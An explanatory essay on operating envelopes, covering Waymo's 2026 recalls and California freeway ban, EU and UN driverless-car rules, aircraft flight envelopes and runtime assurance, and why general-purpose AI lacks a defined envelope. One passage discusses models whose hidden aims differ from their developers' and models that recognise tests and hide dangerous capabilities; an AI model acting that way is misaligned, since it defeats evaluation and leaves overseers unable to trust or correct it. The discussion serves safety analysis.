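# Operational design domains and the lack of one for general-purpose AI

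## What is an operating envelope?

An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions within which someone has shown a system to be acceptably safe, and outside which nobody should use it. In California, for example, the robotaxi company Waymo may carry passengers without a driver only inside a mapped area, and not when snow or ice is widespread on the roads there. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles otherwise allows a wide range of conditions. As of August 2026, Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) covered every type of road from freeways to driveways, every speed limit, rain, fog, day and night. Anyone with the map and a weather record could still check whether a given trip fell inside the envelope.

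Chat assistants usually have no stated operating envelope. Anyone with an account may ask about a tax return, a rash, a contract or a failing marriage, for as many hours as they like, and may paste in a document that nobody at the company has seen. Companies forbid some uses and train the assistant to refuse some requests, but they do not usually specify the users, tasks and conversation lengths for which they have evidence that the assistant is safe.

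Chat assistants are the most familiar kind of general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for AI models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of specialising in one function or domain, and they put the number of users at almost a billion by February 2026. Many of those people bring tasks that no developer listed. The model is the trained network, and the system is the model plus whatever surrounds it, such as the chat window and the filters. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point out that agents act directly on their environment and on the systems they connect to. An agent can move money or delete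 files itself, whereas a bad answer in a chat window usually leads to such harm only if a person acts on it.

The name for an operating envelope varies by field. For driverless cars, it is the operational design domain (ODD). For medical devices, the closest equivalent is the intended use, meaning the purpose, patients, users and setting for which a company markets the device.

### The four parts

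A working envelope has four parts: a stated boundary, evidence from inside that boundary, a way to tell when the system is leaving it, and a fallback.

The boundary has to be something that people outside the company can check. California's regulations use conditions a bystander could observe, such as geographic area, roadway type, speed range and weather. An instruction to use a product with appropriate care would not qualify, because two honest people could disagree about whether a given use complied.

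The evidence has to come from inside the boundary, since that is where people will use the system. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that makers of light driverless vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can apply to deploy. Makers of heavy vehicles must complete 500,000 miles in each phase. Waymo also tells the state that, although it has found its technology "highly transferable", it validates its cars before it starts driverless service in any new area.

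Satellite positioning and a stored map make it easy to check whether a car is still inside its area. Snow is harder to check because it requires judging whether the accumulation has become widespread, early enough for the car to respond. Engineers often give this job to a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks during use whether the system is still inside its envelope. They keep it separate because a system near the limit of its competence may not reliably recognize that limit.

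The fallback is what the system does when it leaves its operating envelope. Waymo designs its cars to reach what regulators call a minimal risk condition, which in practice usually means stopping somewhere safe. If a trained driver is on board, the car also alerts the driver, who can take over. Stopping suits cars but not an aircraft at cruising height or a software agent halfway through a transfer between two bank accounts, so each field has to work out its own fallback.

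In November 2026 Waymo's evidence turned out to be the weak part. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, filed a recall report describing more than a dozen incursions, changed its software and resumed in late July. On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from every freeway in California. It had concluded that the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

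Waymo's cars were within their envelope, because freeways were on the approved list. The DMV now wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles within their operational design domain. An envelope is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and that evidence may be weaker for some conditions than for others. But the envelope gave the DMV a boundary it could move, and Waymo's service on surface streets, which the company puts at over half a million trips a week, continued. When a chat assistant goes badly wrong in one kind of conversation, its maker can retrain it or block a topic, but has no comparable way to show which other kinds of conversation it still handles reliably.

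### What a certificate claims

An approval rests on a claim that, inside an operating envelope E, the rate of serious failure is at most r. Depending on the field, r is measured per mile driven, per flight hour or per patient. Regulators do not always write r down, and many approvals amount to a judgment that the rate is "low enough", but the claim still has this form.

The claim leaves out everything beyond E. Suppose that a share p of actual use falls inside the envelope, where the failure rate is r_in, and that the rest falls outside it, where the failure rate is r_out. Then:

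overall failure rate = p × r_in + (1 − p) × r_out

The certificate caps r_in at r but sets no limit on r_out, which could be just as low (Waymo's experience of moving to new cities suggests that it sometimes is) or a thousand times higher. As an invented example, let r_in be one serious failure per million miles and r_out one per thousand. If one mile in a thousand falls outside the envelope, the overall rate is about two per million, double the rate inside it. If one mile in a hundred falls outside, the overall rate is about eleven per million. The monitor and the fallback are meant to keep p close to 1. If a product has no E, nobody can determine p, so nobody can keep it close to 1.

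Even inside E, the rate is an average over kinds of situations, weighted by how often each occurs in actual use. Engineers call these frequencies the operational profile. The average can be excellent even if one uncommon situation goes badly every time. Potter notes Waymo's claim of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles over its driverless miles. The Route 101 freeway incursion does not contradict that figure, because by the company's account it involved no injuries or collisions and so would not be counted as a crash.

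### Hazards, safety cases and learned models

The DMV acted on a hazard, which *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) defines as a situation that could give rise to harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong dosage rate. What counts as a hazard depends heavily on the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers have to limit the force it applies on contact. In a factory, the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

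For the same reason, the definition of a safety case includes the setting. Regulators in many industries base their approvals on this document, which McDermid and colleagues describe as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined operating environment. Without a defined operating environment, developers cannot write a safety case, at least in this traditional sense.

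Engineers usually build such an argument by tracing causes. Fault tree analysis starts from a hazard and works down to the basic faults that could produce it, such as a sticking valve. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the known ways a component fails and works up to the effect on the whole system. Both methods need a design that people can read, because the analysis relies on someone having designed the valve, knowing what it is for, and being able to work out what follows if it sticks.

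Engineers can learn much less from reading a learned model than from reading a conventional program. A person writes the program's instructions, whereas the model's behaviour comes from training on data. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes how data passes through layers of simple connected units. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections. This process finds the patterns that the network relies on, and an individual weight does not have a specific function as a valve does. An engineer can print out every weight and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to an unfamiliar request. The report describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

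Confidence in a learned model therefore rests largely on testing it on many cases and counting the failures. Driverless cars also rely on learned models, at least for vision, so opacity does not by itself rule out an envelope. If anything, opacity makes an envelope more important, because test results apply most directly to conditions that resemble the tests. For general-purpose AI, even the tests are unreliable. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

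### Why the gap worries people

People who fear severe harm from advanced AI have a particular reason to care about operating envelopes. Their worst case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this, but noted progress in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. By July, Bengio and colleagues were describing control-undermining capabilities and behaviours as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, in the Singapore Consensus. Suppose training has given a model aims slightly different from those its developers intended. If nobody can inspect those aims, developers can judge them only by the model's behaviour, and both sets of aims may produce the same behaviour in every situation tested. The difference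 would first appear in an untested situation. A good envelope makes such situations rare, but an agent that takes any task from any user may meet them every day. If the agent can recognise when it is being tested, ordinary use is itself an untested condition.

### Two answers

Whether general-purpose AI can have an operating envelope is disputed. On one view it can, provided that the envelope is defined for a particular deployment and not for the model. A shipping company using a model fine-tuned to plan voyages for autonomous vessels, an application that McDermid and colleagues mention, would then have to show that the model is safe for that job, with those inputs and permissions, but not that it is safe in general. Parts of such an envelope have already been outlined. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus lists ten principles for managing agents, and three of them, validated deployment,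 runtime assurance and interruptibility, correspond fairly well to evidence, detection and fallback. Another is least privilege, the rule that an agent should have no more access than its task needs. This limits what the agent can do but not which situations it will meet.

On the other view, a general-purpose system cannot have an operating envelope. McDermid and colleagues describe a smaller version of the problem, in which engineers try to analyse the safety of a flat electric motor without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The engineers have to work through every arrangement, such as a motor on each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle, which McDermid and colleagues found more complex than analysing one actual design. A motor has a limited number of arrangements, but a general-purpose assistant has as many uses as people think up, and they value it largely because it can do jobs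 nobody listed in advance. An envelope narrow enough to test would remove much of that value, while one broad enough to preserve it would include many uses nobody has tried.

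## How are driverless cars bounded?

Engineers who build driverless cars take much of their shared vocabulary for operating limits from J3016, a document first issued in 2014 by SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British Standards Institution, repeats the J3016 definition of an ODD as the set of operating conditions under which a system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place and time of day, and whether things such as lane markings or oncoming traffic must be present or absent on the road.

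The definition covers only design. An engineer can design a car for fog and be wrong about how well it handles it. So an ODD is an operating envelope in the full sense only when there is also good evidence that the car can handle every condition on the list. Much of Waymo's trouble in 2026 came from the difference between what its cars were designed to handle and what they had been shown to handle.

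### Level 4 and Level 5

J3016 sorts driving features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), according to how a person and the system divide what the standard calls the dynamic driving task. This task covers steering, braking, watching the road and responding to events, but not choosing the destination. At Levels 1 and 2 the feature does part of the task while a driver supervises. From Level 3 upwards the system does the whole task while it is engaged.

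Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who handles the fallback, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) defines as the response to a relevant system failure or to leaving the ODD. A Level 3 system may ask a person in the car to take over, so somebody has to stay ready to drive. A Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop by itself, so everyone on board can be asleep. The standard gives modest examples: a shuttle that serves a corporate campus and a delivery vehicle that works within a central business district. French traffic law draws a similar line. DGITM (2022), the French government's transport directorate, cites a definition under which a highly automated system can respond to any hazard or failure inside its design domain without asking anyone to take back control.

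Level 5 removes that last condition. SAE's example is a car that can drive itself on every mapped road in the United States that a human driver could manage. The user only enters a destination. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the international standard for writing ODDs, describes a Level 5 ODD as unlimited. A Level 5 car would be the closest thing on the road to a general-purpose assistant, although it would still only drive.

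The levels record the role that the designers intended for the system, not how well it drives, just as a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver. A higher level therefore does not mean better driving. Level 4 includes both the campus shuttle and a Waymo that covers freeways and driveways, so the level does not indicate how wide an ODD is. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, which carries the 2021 text, assigns levels to features rather than cars. One vehicle might have a Level 3 feature for freeway traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking, each with its own ODD.

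### An ODD written out

J3016 defines the ODD but does not prescribe how to write one. AVSC (2020), a consortium of automated-vehicle companies, advises developers to describe an ODD through parameters with measurable ranges. ASAM, which writes standards for the car industry, gives simple examples, such as a low-speed shuttle on set routes or a motorway system for a dry four-lane divided road.

The table below shows what a fuller operational design domain might look like for an invented robotaxi service in a medium-sized city. The attributes mostly follow the conditions that EU law requires a car to be able to recognise. The numbers are illustrative.

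| Attribute | Limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Streets inside a mapped zone of 90 square kilometres | Satellite positioning and stored map |
| Road category | Paved city streets with a speed limit of 40 mph or less | Stored map |
| Lane markings | Visible on at least one side of the lane | Cameras |
| Rain | No more than 10 mm per hour | Rain sensor and weather service |
| Snow and ice | None on the road surface | Cameras, thermometer and weather service |
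| Fog | Visibility of at least 150 metres | Cameras and laser scanners |
| Light | Daylight, or street lighting of at least 5 lux | Light sensor |
| Time of day | 5 a.m. to 1 a.m. | Clock |
| Road works | No closure on the city's published list along the route | City data feed |

Some of these limits are much easier to enforce than others. A dispatcher can check the area, road category and time before the car moves, but visibility can change within a minute. The road-works limit depends on the city's list, which will omit a crew that arrived half an hour ago to repair a burst pipe.

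The limits in the table also affect one another. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v² / 2a to stop. Under EU rules, a controlled stop should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 40 metres to stop, so the fog limit of 150 metres leaves about 110 metres, or six seconds of driving, to notice a problem and find somewhere to pull over. At 65 mph, stopping takes about 106 metres, which leaves only a second and a half. A company that added freeways to the table without changing the fog limit would have approved a combination of speed and fog that it might never have tested.

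There is also no row for standing water. The rain limit does not cover it, because a dip in the road can stay flooded long after the rain has stopped. A developer could add a row, but someone would first have to think of the hazard.

### At the edge of the ODD

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what a driverless car must do as it nears the limits of its ODD. Before a trip, the system must be able to determine whether the conditions for activating it are met. During the trip, it must detect when one of them fails and anticipate an exit from the ODD, since a car that reacts only after fog has closed in has lost part of its safety margin.

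When the car reaches the boundary, it must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It signals its intention to passengers and other road users, for example with hazard lights, and slows to a stop in the safest place available given the traffic and the road. It may brake harder than the usual 4 metres per second squared if the vehicle has a severe failure. The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, which the regulation defines as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle" that reduces the risk of a crash. If the service has an on-board or remote operator, the car must warn that person too.

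The car has to stay there until its own checks or an operator confirms that the cause is gone. Operators may ask a stationary car to move to a better spot at no more than 6 km/h, but they may not take over the driving from the automated system.

A stopped car is usually safer than one driving in conditions it cannot handle, but it can still be a hazard. SAE notes that some Level 3 features can stop on their own only where there is an empty shoulder beside the lane. A Level 4 car cannot rely on a person to take over, so it also needs a way to deal with roads that have no shoulder. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of Waymos stuck between railroad crossings and halted at intersections during a power outage. Draft UN guidance uses a slightly more modest name for the end state, "mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs'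 *ADS* (2026), a summary of the guidance on a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

Stopping too readily can also cause problems. Since 2026, EU rules have allowed a self-parking car to continue its trip if it only seemed to leave its ODD, for instance because of a brief error in its estimated position, and then confirms that it is still inside. Without a rule like this, a few seconds of bad satellite signal could leave a car blocking a ramp.

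If the car does not recognise that a condition has failed, it never begins the manoeuvre. It may also recognise the failure and carry on anyway. Waymo's fleet did both in 2026.

### What the law requires

The EU regulation has been in force since September 2022. It covers three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a predefined route between fixed points, and automated valet parking. A Level 5 car therefore could not be approved under it for unrestricted driving. The manufacturer chooses the ODD, describes it in the application, and writes an operating manual that lists restrictions such as speed limits, dedicated lanes or "no snow". The manual goes to the approval authority and becomes an annex to the certificate, so the limits are part of what the authority approves.

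The law lets the manufacturer decide how wide the ODD is, but the manufacturer cannot leave out the difficult parts of ordinary driving. The regulation lists road works, police officers, emergency vehicles and debris among the objects and events that a car may have to handle inside its ODD. Overall, the car must not pose a higher risk to passengers and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would in comparable services and situations within the ODD.

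The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules with effect from 24 March 2026. Until then, manufacturers had to use a small-series scheme that allowed at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year across the Union. The Commission lifted this cap first for valet parking, because the technology was already available for mass production, and kept it for robotaxis.

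The new annex shows how much a tight boundary simplifies approval. A self-parking car may not exceed 30 km/h and may start or finish its trip only in a parking space or a designated transfer area. It must avoid hitting anyone or anything in its path. The Commission was also able to list the basic tests. Testers place the smallest object the car should detect behind a curve, near the top and bottom of a ramp, and in the middle of a parking space, and check that the car stops. Approval authorities can add scenarios. A comparable list for a city the size of Los Angeles would be far longer, and it would be hard to know whether it was complete.

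The United Nations rules are newer and broader. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, WP.29, a forum where several dozen governments coordinate vehicle rules, adopted two texts on 24 June 2026. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals. The draft that Sidley summarised in March required manufacturers to state the ODD in terms of geography, roads, speed limits, weather, light and traffic.

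The UN texts depend less on set tests than the valet-parking annex does. According to the session record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than on strict pass/fail criteria. This makes sense when each manufacturer sets its own ODD, since a single test course could not suit both a campus shuttle and a freeway truck. The benchmark is driving at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

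GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a compromise proposal to replace the word "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" in the draft guidance's passage on cars operating outside their ODD. The change makes sense because fog can put a car outside its ODD without anyone breaking a rule. In May an expert from the group Sentient Futures asked the drafters to count animals as road users. Some of the others wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters postponed the question to a later meeting.

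Neither UN text yet binds manufacturers directly. In *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explains that, after the vote on a Global Technical Regulation, countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start their own processes for writing some or all of it into national law, and to give written notice if they conclude that they cannot. No. 26 therefore has force only where a country has adopted it. No. 185 has not yet taken effect. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the 1958 agreement's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. UN News had expected the new rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote, but that timing does not fit No. 185.

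### Waymo in 2026

In 2026, Waymo's American fleet operated under state permits, such as California's, and federal recall law, not under any of these rules. Recall law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA and remedy it. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can carry out a recall by updating their software or changing where and when they may drive, rather than asking individual owners to visit a dealer.

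On 20 April an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, but drove on at reduced speed instead of stopping. Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads, which could lead to loss of control.

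Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day. It changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather-related controls and map changes. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later, and NHTSA received the report, covering 3,791 vehicles, on 6 May. By then every affected car had been running under the narrower limits for more than two weeks, while engineers worked on a permanent remedy. Waymo could act this quickly because it controls the maps and decides where each car goes.

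The new limit excluded places and times where a flood was likely, because a map and a forecast can identify those before the car arrives. This is cruder than excluding only actual floods, and it presumably kept cars off many dry roads.

Waymo's cars did worse on freeways. In six separate events on 11 and 19 April, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars notice closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the second explanation is right, at least some of the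 cars may have detected the closure and entered anyway.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. In its first filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles capable of driverless freeway travel and promised software improvements. According to the updated filing of 2 July, new software began reaching the cars on 16 June, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June. Potter dates the return of freeway rides to late July, so paying passengers may have come back later than the cars. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and gave its remote staff more ability to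 help a car that had entered one.

The incidents resumed a little over three months after the freeways reopened. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the later recall documents that Waymos were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and in three more on 9 November. These included the three-car incursion near Burlingame. The attempt to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 came a day later. The summer update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

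California barred driverless Waymos from its freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026) that the latest incidents had come after restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar events in May. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets too, to "evaluate our performance", it told Paoletto. A new recall at the end of November, 26E086, covered 4,488 vehicles, including the newer sixth-generation cars that the June recall had left out. For now, the remedy is to keep the recalled vehicles off freeways.

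### Shrinking an ODD and widening it again

In hindsight, Waymo resumed freeway driving too early. The first cars returned only nine days after the first software updates, and the problem recurred in the autumn despite whatever testing the company had done. The updates may still have helped. The filings record thirteen events in April and May and eleven in October and November, but not how many construction zones the cars passed correctly in either period. If the fleet drove many more freeway miles in the autumn, the rate could have fallen considerably and still been too high. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the autumn incidents, but the DMV still judged the hazard imminent because the zones had construction workers in them.

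Until November, Waymo decided both when to take its cars off the freeways and when to return them. This works well for withdrawal, because Waymo had the data first and acted within a day of the events of 18 May. Returning the cars requires judging that the evidence is now good enough, and Waymo loses money for as long as they stay off the freeways. In California, Waymo can still withdraw its cars whenever it likes, but it now cannot return to the freeways without a driver until it has shown the DMV that its corrections work. According to Paoletto, Waymo plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car, which lets it gather evidence about highway driving without relying on the system to be safe there.

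Excluding only construction zones from the ODD, and keeping the rest of the freeways, would not have helped much. A car has to recognise a construction zone to stay out of it, and failing to do so was part of what had gone wrong. Published closure lists cover planned works, but the Phoenix incursions involved planned works too. Waymo had to use a boundary it could enforce with a map, so it excluded all freeways, including the great majority of miles that presumably had no construction.

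A company cannot avoid some conditions by restricting where its cars drive. On the day of the new freeway recall, Waymo issued another for cars that failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled to them by hand. Officers can direct traffic on any street in the service area, such as after a crash or a burst water main, and no map can show where this will happen. Waymo could take its cars off the freeways overnight, but it could keep them away from police officers only by not running them at all. The EU regulation treats police officers as something that a car may meet anywhere in its ODD and must be able to handle.

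## How are aircraft bounded?

Once engineers have measured how a wing behaves at several airspeeds and loads, they can calculate fairly accurately what it will do at the airspeeds and loads in between. They can therefore clear an aircraft for a whole region of flight, called the flight envelope, after testing a small part of it. The flight envelope is the part of an aircraft's operating envelope that deals with speed and strength, and other limits cover matters such as altitude, icing and crosswind. Driverless cars are less predictable than wings, and one can handle a hundred construction zones correctly and still drive into the next.

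### The V-n diagram

Engineers draw the flight envelope as a V-n diagram, a graph with airspeed (V) along the bottom and load factor (n) up the side. Load factor is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. It is 1 in steady level flight. In a steep turn or sharp pull-up it might be 2, or "2 g", so the wings carry twice the aircraft's weight and the passengers feel twice as heavy. When it is negative, the air pushes the wings down and loose objects rise towards the ceiling.

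The left edge of the diagram comes from aerodynamics. At any given speed a wing can produce only so much lift before it stalls, and that maximum grows with the square of the speed. If V_s is the stalling speed in level flight, then:

highest possible load factor = (V / V_s)²

A hypothetical airliner that stalls at 130 knots has just enough lift at that speed to support its weight. It can pull 2.5 g at 206 knots, and it could pull 4 g at 260 knots if its wings were strong enough.

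The strength of the structure sets the top and bottom edges of the diagram. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Standards* (2022), known as Part 25, contain the American design rules for airliners. They define limit loads as the highest loads expected in service. Under *14 CFR 25.337*, the upper limit must be at least 2.1 + 24,000 / (W + 10,000), where W is the maximum take-off weight in pounds, and never less than 2.5. The formula reaches 2.5 at 50,000 pounds, so almost all passenger jets have a minimum of 2.5 g. The structure must also withstand a negative load of at least −1 g up to the design cruising speed. This requirement shrinks steadily to zero at the design dive speed, which forms the right edge of the diagram. Under the section headed *Flight maneuvering envelope*, the structure must be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside these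 edges.

Engineers then add a margin. Under the section headed *Factor of safety*, they multiply limit loads by 1.5, so an airliner built for 2.5 g must survive 3.75 g, although it may bend permanently. Manufacturers usually demonstrate this by pulling up the wings of a complete airframe in a test rig. In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke in such a test at 145 percent of limit load, just short of the required 150. Airbus added about 30 kilograms of reinforcement and did not have to repeat the test, because the first one had shown that its calculations were nearly right.

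### Flying past the limit

Airliners have a maximum operating speed, which pilots must not deliberately exceed. Before approval, test pilots dive the aircraft well beyond that speed. They check for heavy vibration, weakening controls and flutter, in which the airflow and a flexing wing reinforce each other's movement until the wing breaks.

One permitted way to set an airliner's design dive speed is to calculate how fast it would go in a hypothetical mishap. The calculation assumes that something tips the aircraft, flying at its design cruising speed, into a path 7.5 degrees steeper. The crew takes 20 seconds to respond and then pulls up gently, at 1.5 g. The design dive speed must be at least as high as the speed the aircraft reaches. Flutter calculations extend to 15 percent above the dive speed. Passengers therefore fly within a smaller region than test pilots have flown, and engineers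 have analyzed a larger region than either.

### Why a few tested points are enough

Engineers can calculate what happens between test conditions because they know the equations. Until metal yields, its strain is proportional to the load, so a gauge on the wing should read about two-thirds more at 2.5 g than at 1.5 g. If it does not, the engineers learn that their calculation is wrong well before anything breaks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), manufacturers must check their load calculations against measurements in flight unless they can show that their methods are reliable.

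The same regulations limit extrapolation. An aircraft must remain controllable when its trim, the tail setting that holds the nose steady, is wrong. Test pilots can show this by flying the full range from −1 g to +2.5 g, or by flying from 0 g to 2 g and extrapolating to the rest. But if the control forces come close to reversing during the narrower test, the pilots must fly from that point to the limit of the full range.

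Aircraft also have relatively few variables that matter, such as airspeed, load factor, altitude, weight and balance. Suppose the load on some part of the wing can change by at most L for each knot of airspeed, and pilots test every d knots. Every speed in the range is then within d/2 knots of a tested one, so the load at any speed is within L × d/2 of a measured load. With only a few variables, engineers can cover the whole region this way and concentrate on its corners, where loads are usually highest.

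This reasoning is weaker where behaviour changes abruptly. Flutter can set in after a speed increase of only a few knots, and air flows differently around an aircraft nearing the speed of sound. Test pilots therefore approach the fastest conditions in small steps while engineers on the ground watch the data.

A learned model that finds the runway in a camera image lacks most of these advantages. Nobody has an equation for how its answer should change as the picture changes. L is either unknown or too large to be useful, since researchers can often reverse an image classifier's answer by altering pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. The model also has far too many input variables. A one-megapixel black-and-white image has a million, and trying just two values of each would take 2^1,000,000 images. Most of those would be noise that no camera will record, but engineers have no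 formula for picking out the realistic ones.

The practice of testing aircraft beyond their limits partly carries over to AI models. A developer can test a model in thicker fog than its limit allows, much as a test pilot dives an aircraft past its maximum permitted speed. But unusual objects on the runway, such as a hare or a fallen ladder, can't be ranked by how far they are beyond the limit.

Small models are easier to bound. A collision-avoidance network whose only inputs are a few distances, speeds and angles has about as many variables as a V-n diagram with altitude and weight added. Engineers can sometimes prove how such a network behaves for every input in a given range.

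### Keeping the aircraft inside

Regulators first enforce the envelope through type certification. They approve a design after reviewing its calculations and tests, including evidence that a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The resulting limits go into the flight manual, and pilots have to follow them. Pilots also need a licence and usually a rating for that type of airliner. A striped marker on the speed display shows the maximum speed, and a warning sounds if the aircraft exceeds it.

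On older aircraft, a pilot who ignores the warning can keep accelerating. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces and can limit how far they move, a feature called envelope protection. In normal operation, an Airbus will not exceed about 2.5 g however hard the pilot pulls, and its computers keep the wing below the angle at which it would stall. Boeing's 777 and 787 make the controls heavier near the limits but let a pilot who uses enough force exceed them, on the view that an emergency may justify it.

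Part 25 relaxes some strength requirements for aircraft with this kind of enforcement. Manufacturers may design for load factors below the usual minimums if features of the aircraft make it impossible to exceed the lower values in flight.

Engineers use a more general version, called runtime assurance, for controllers that are too complex to verify. The complex controller flies the aircraft while a simple, verified controller stands by. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft if it took over at the next check, and switches to it before recovery becomes impossible.

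Suppose an experimental controller is flying a drone that must not hit the ground and cannot descend faster than 10 metres per second. The simple controller can slow a descent by 2 metres per second every second, so it needs 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the height twice a second, the drone can fall another 5 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller as soon as it finds the drone at 30 metres or lower. This calculation does not depend on how the experimental controller works, so that controller could be a neural network that nobody understands.

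The computer scientist Lui Sha described this pattern in 2001. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller had a simpler backup based on the older 747. The pattern works only if the sensors are reliable and engineers know which states the backup can recover from. For an AI agent, the second condition would mean knowing which of its actions someone could still undo.

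### Two failures

On 1 June 2009 Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, was cruising at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers could no longer reliably work out how close the aircraft was to a stall, so they switched to a mode without stall protection, leaving the crew as the fallback.

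One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up and largely kept it there. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, stalled and fell into the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The airspeed readings had been wrong for less than a minute. French investigators found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude.

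The stall warning also failed outside the conditions its designers had planned for. It shut off when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. When a co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the airspeed reading became valid again and the warning came back on.

Giving control to the crew was a reasonable response to bad data, but the protections had made stalls so unlikely in normal flying that the crew had little practice avoiding one without them. A Level 3 car creates a similar problem when it asks someone who has not been driving to take over.

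The 737 MAX accidents began when Boeing widened the conditions in which a software system could act. The aircraft's new engines were larger and sat further forward, which made its nose rise too easily when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. At first, MCAS was for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It acted only if it detected both a steep angle and a high load factor, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

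In 2016, after flight tests showed similar handling problems near a low-speed stall, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. It removed the load-factor condition and raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, since the tail has less effect at low speed. Boeing did not reassess the hazard to reflect these changes. It had classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing's simulator tests had never included an activation that reached the full 2.5 degrees.

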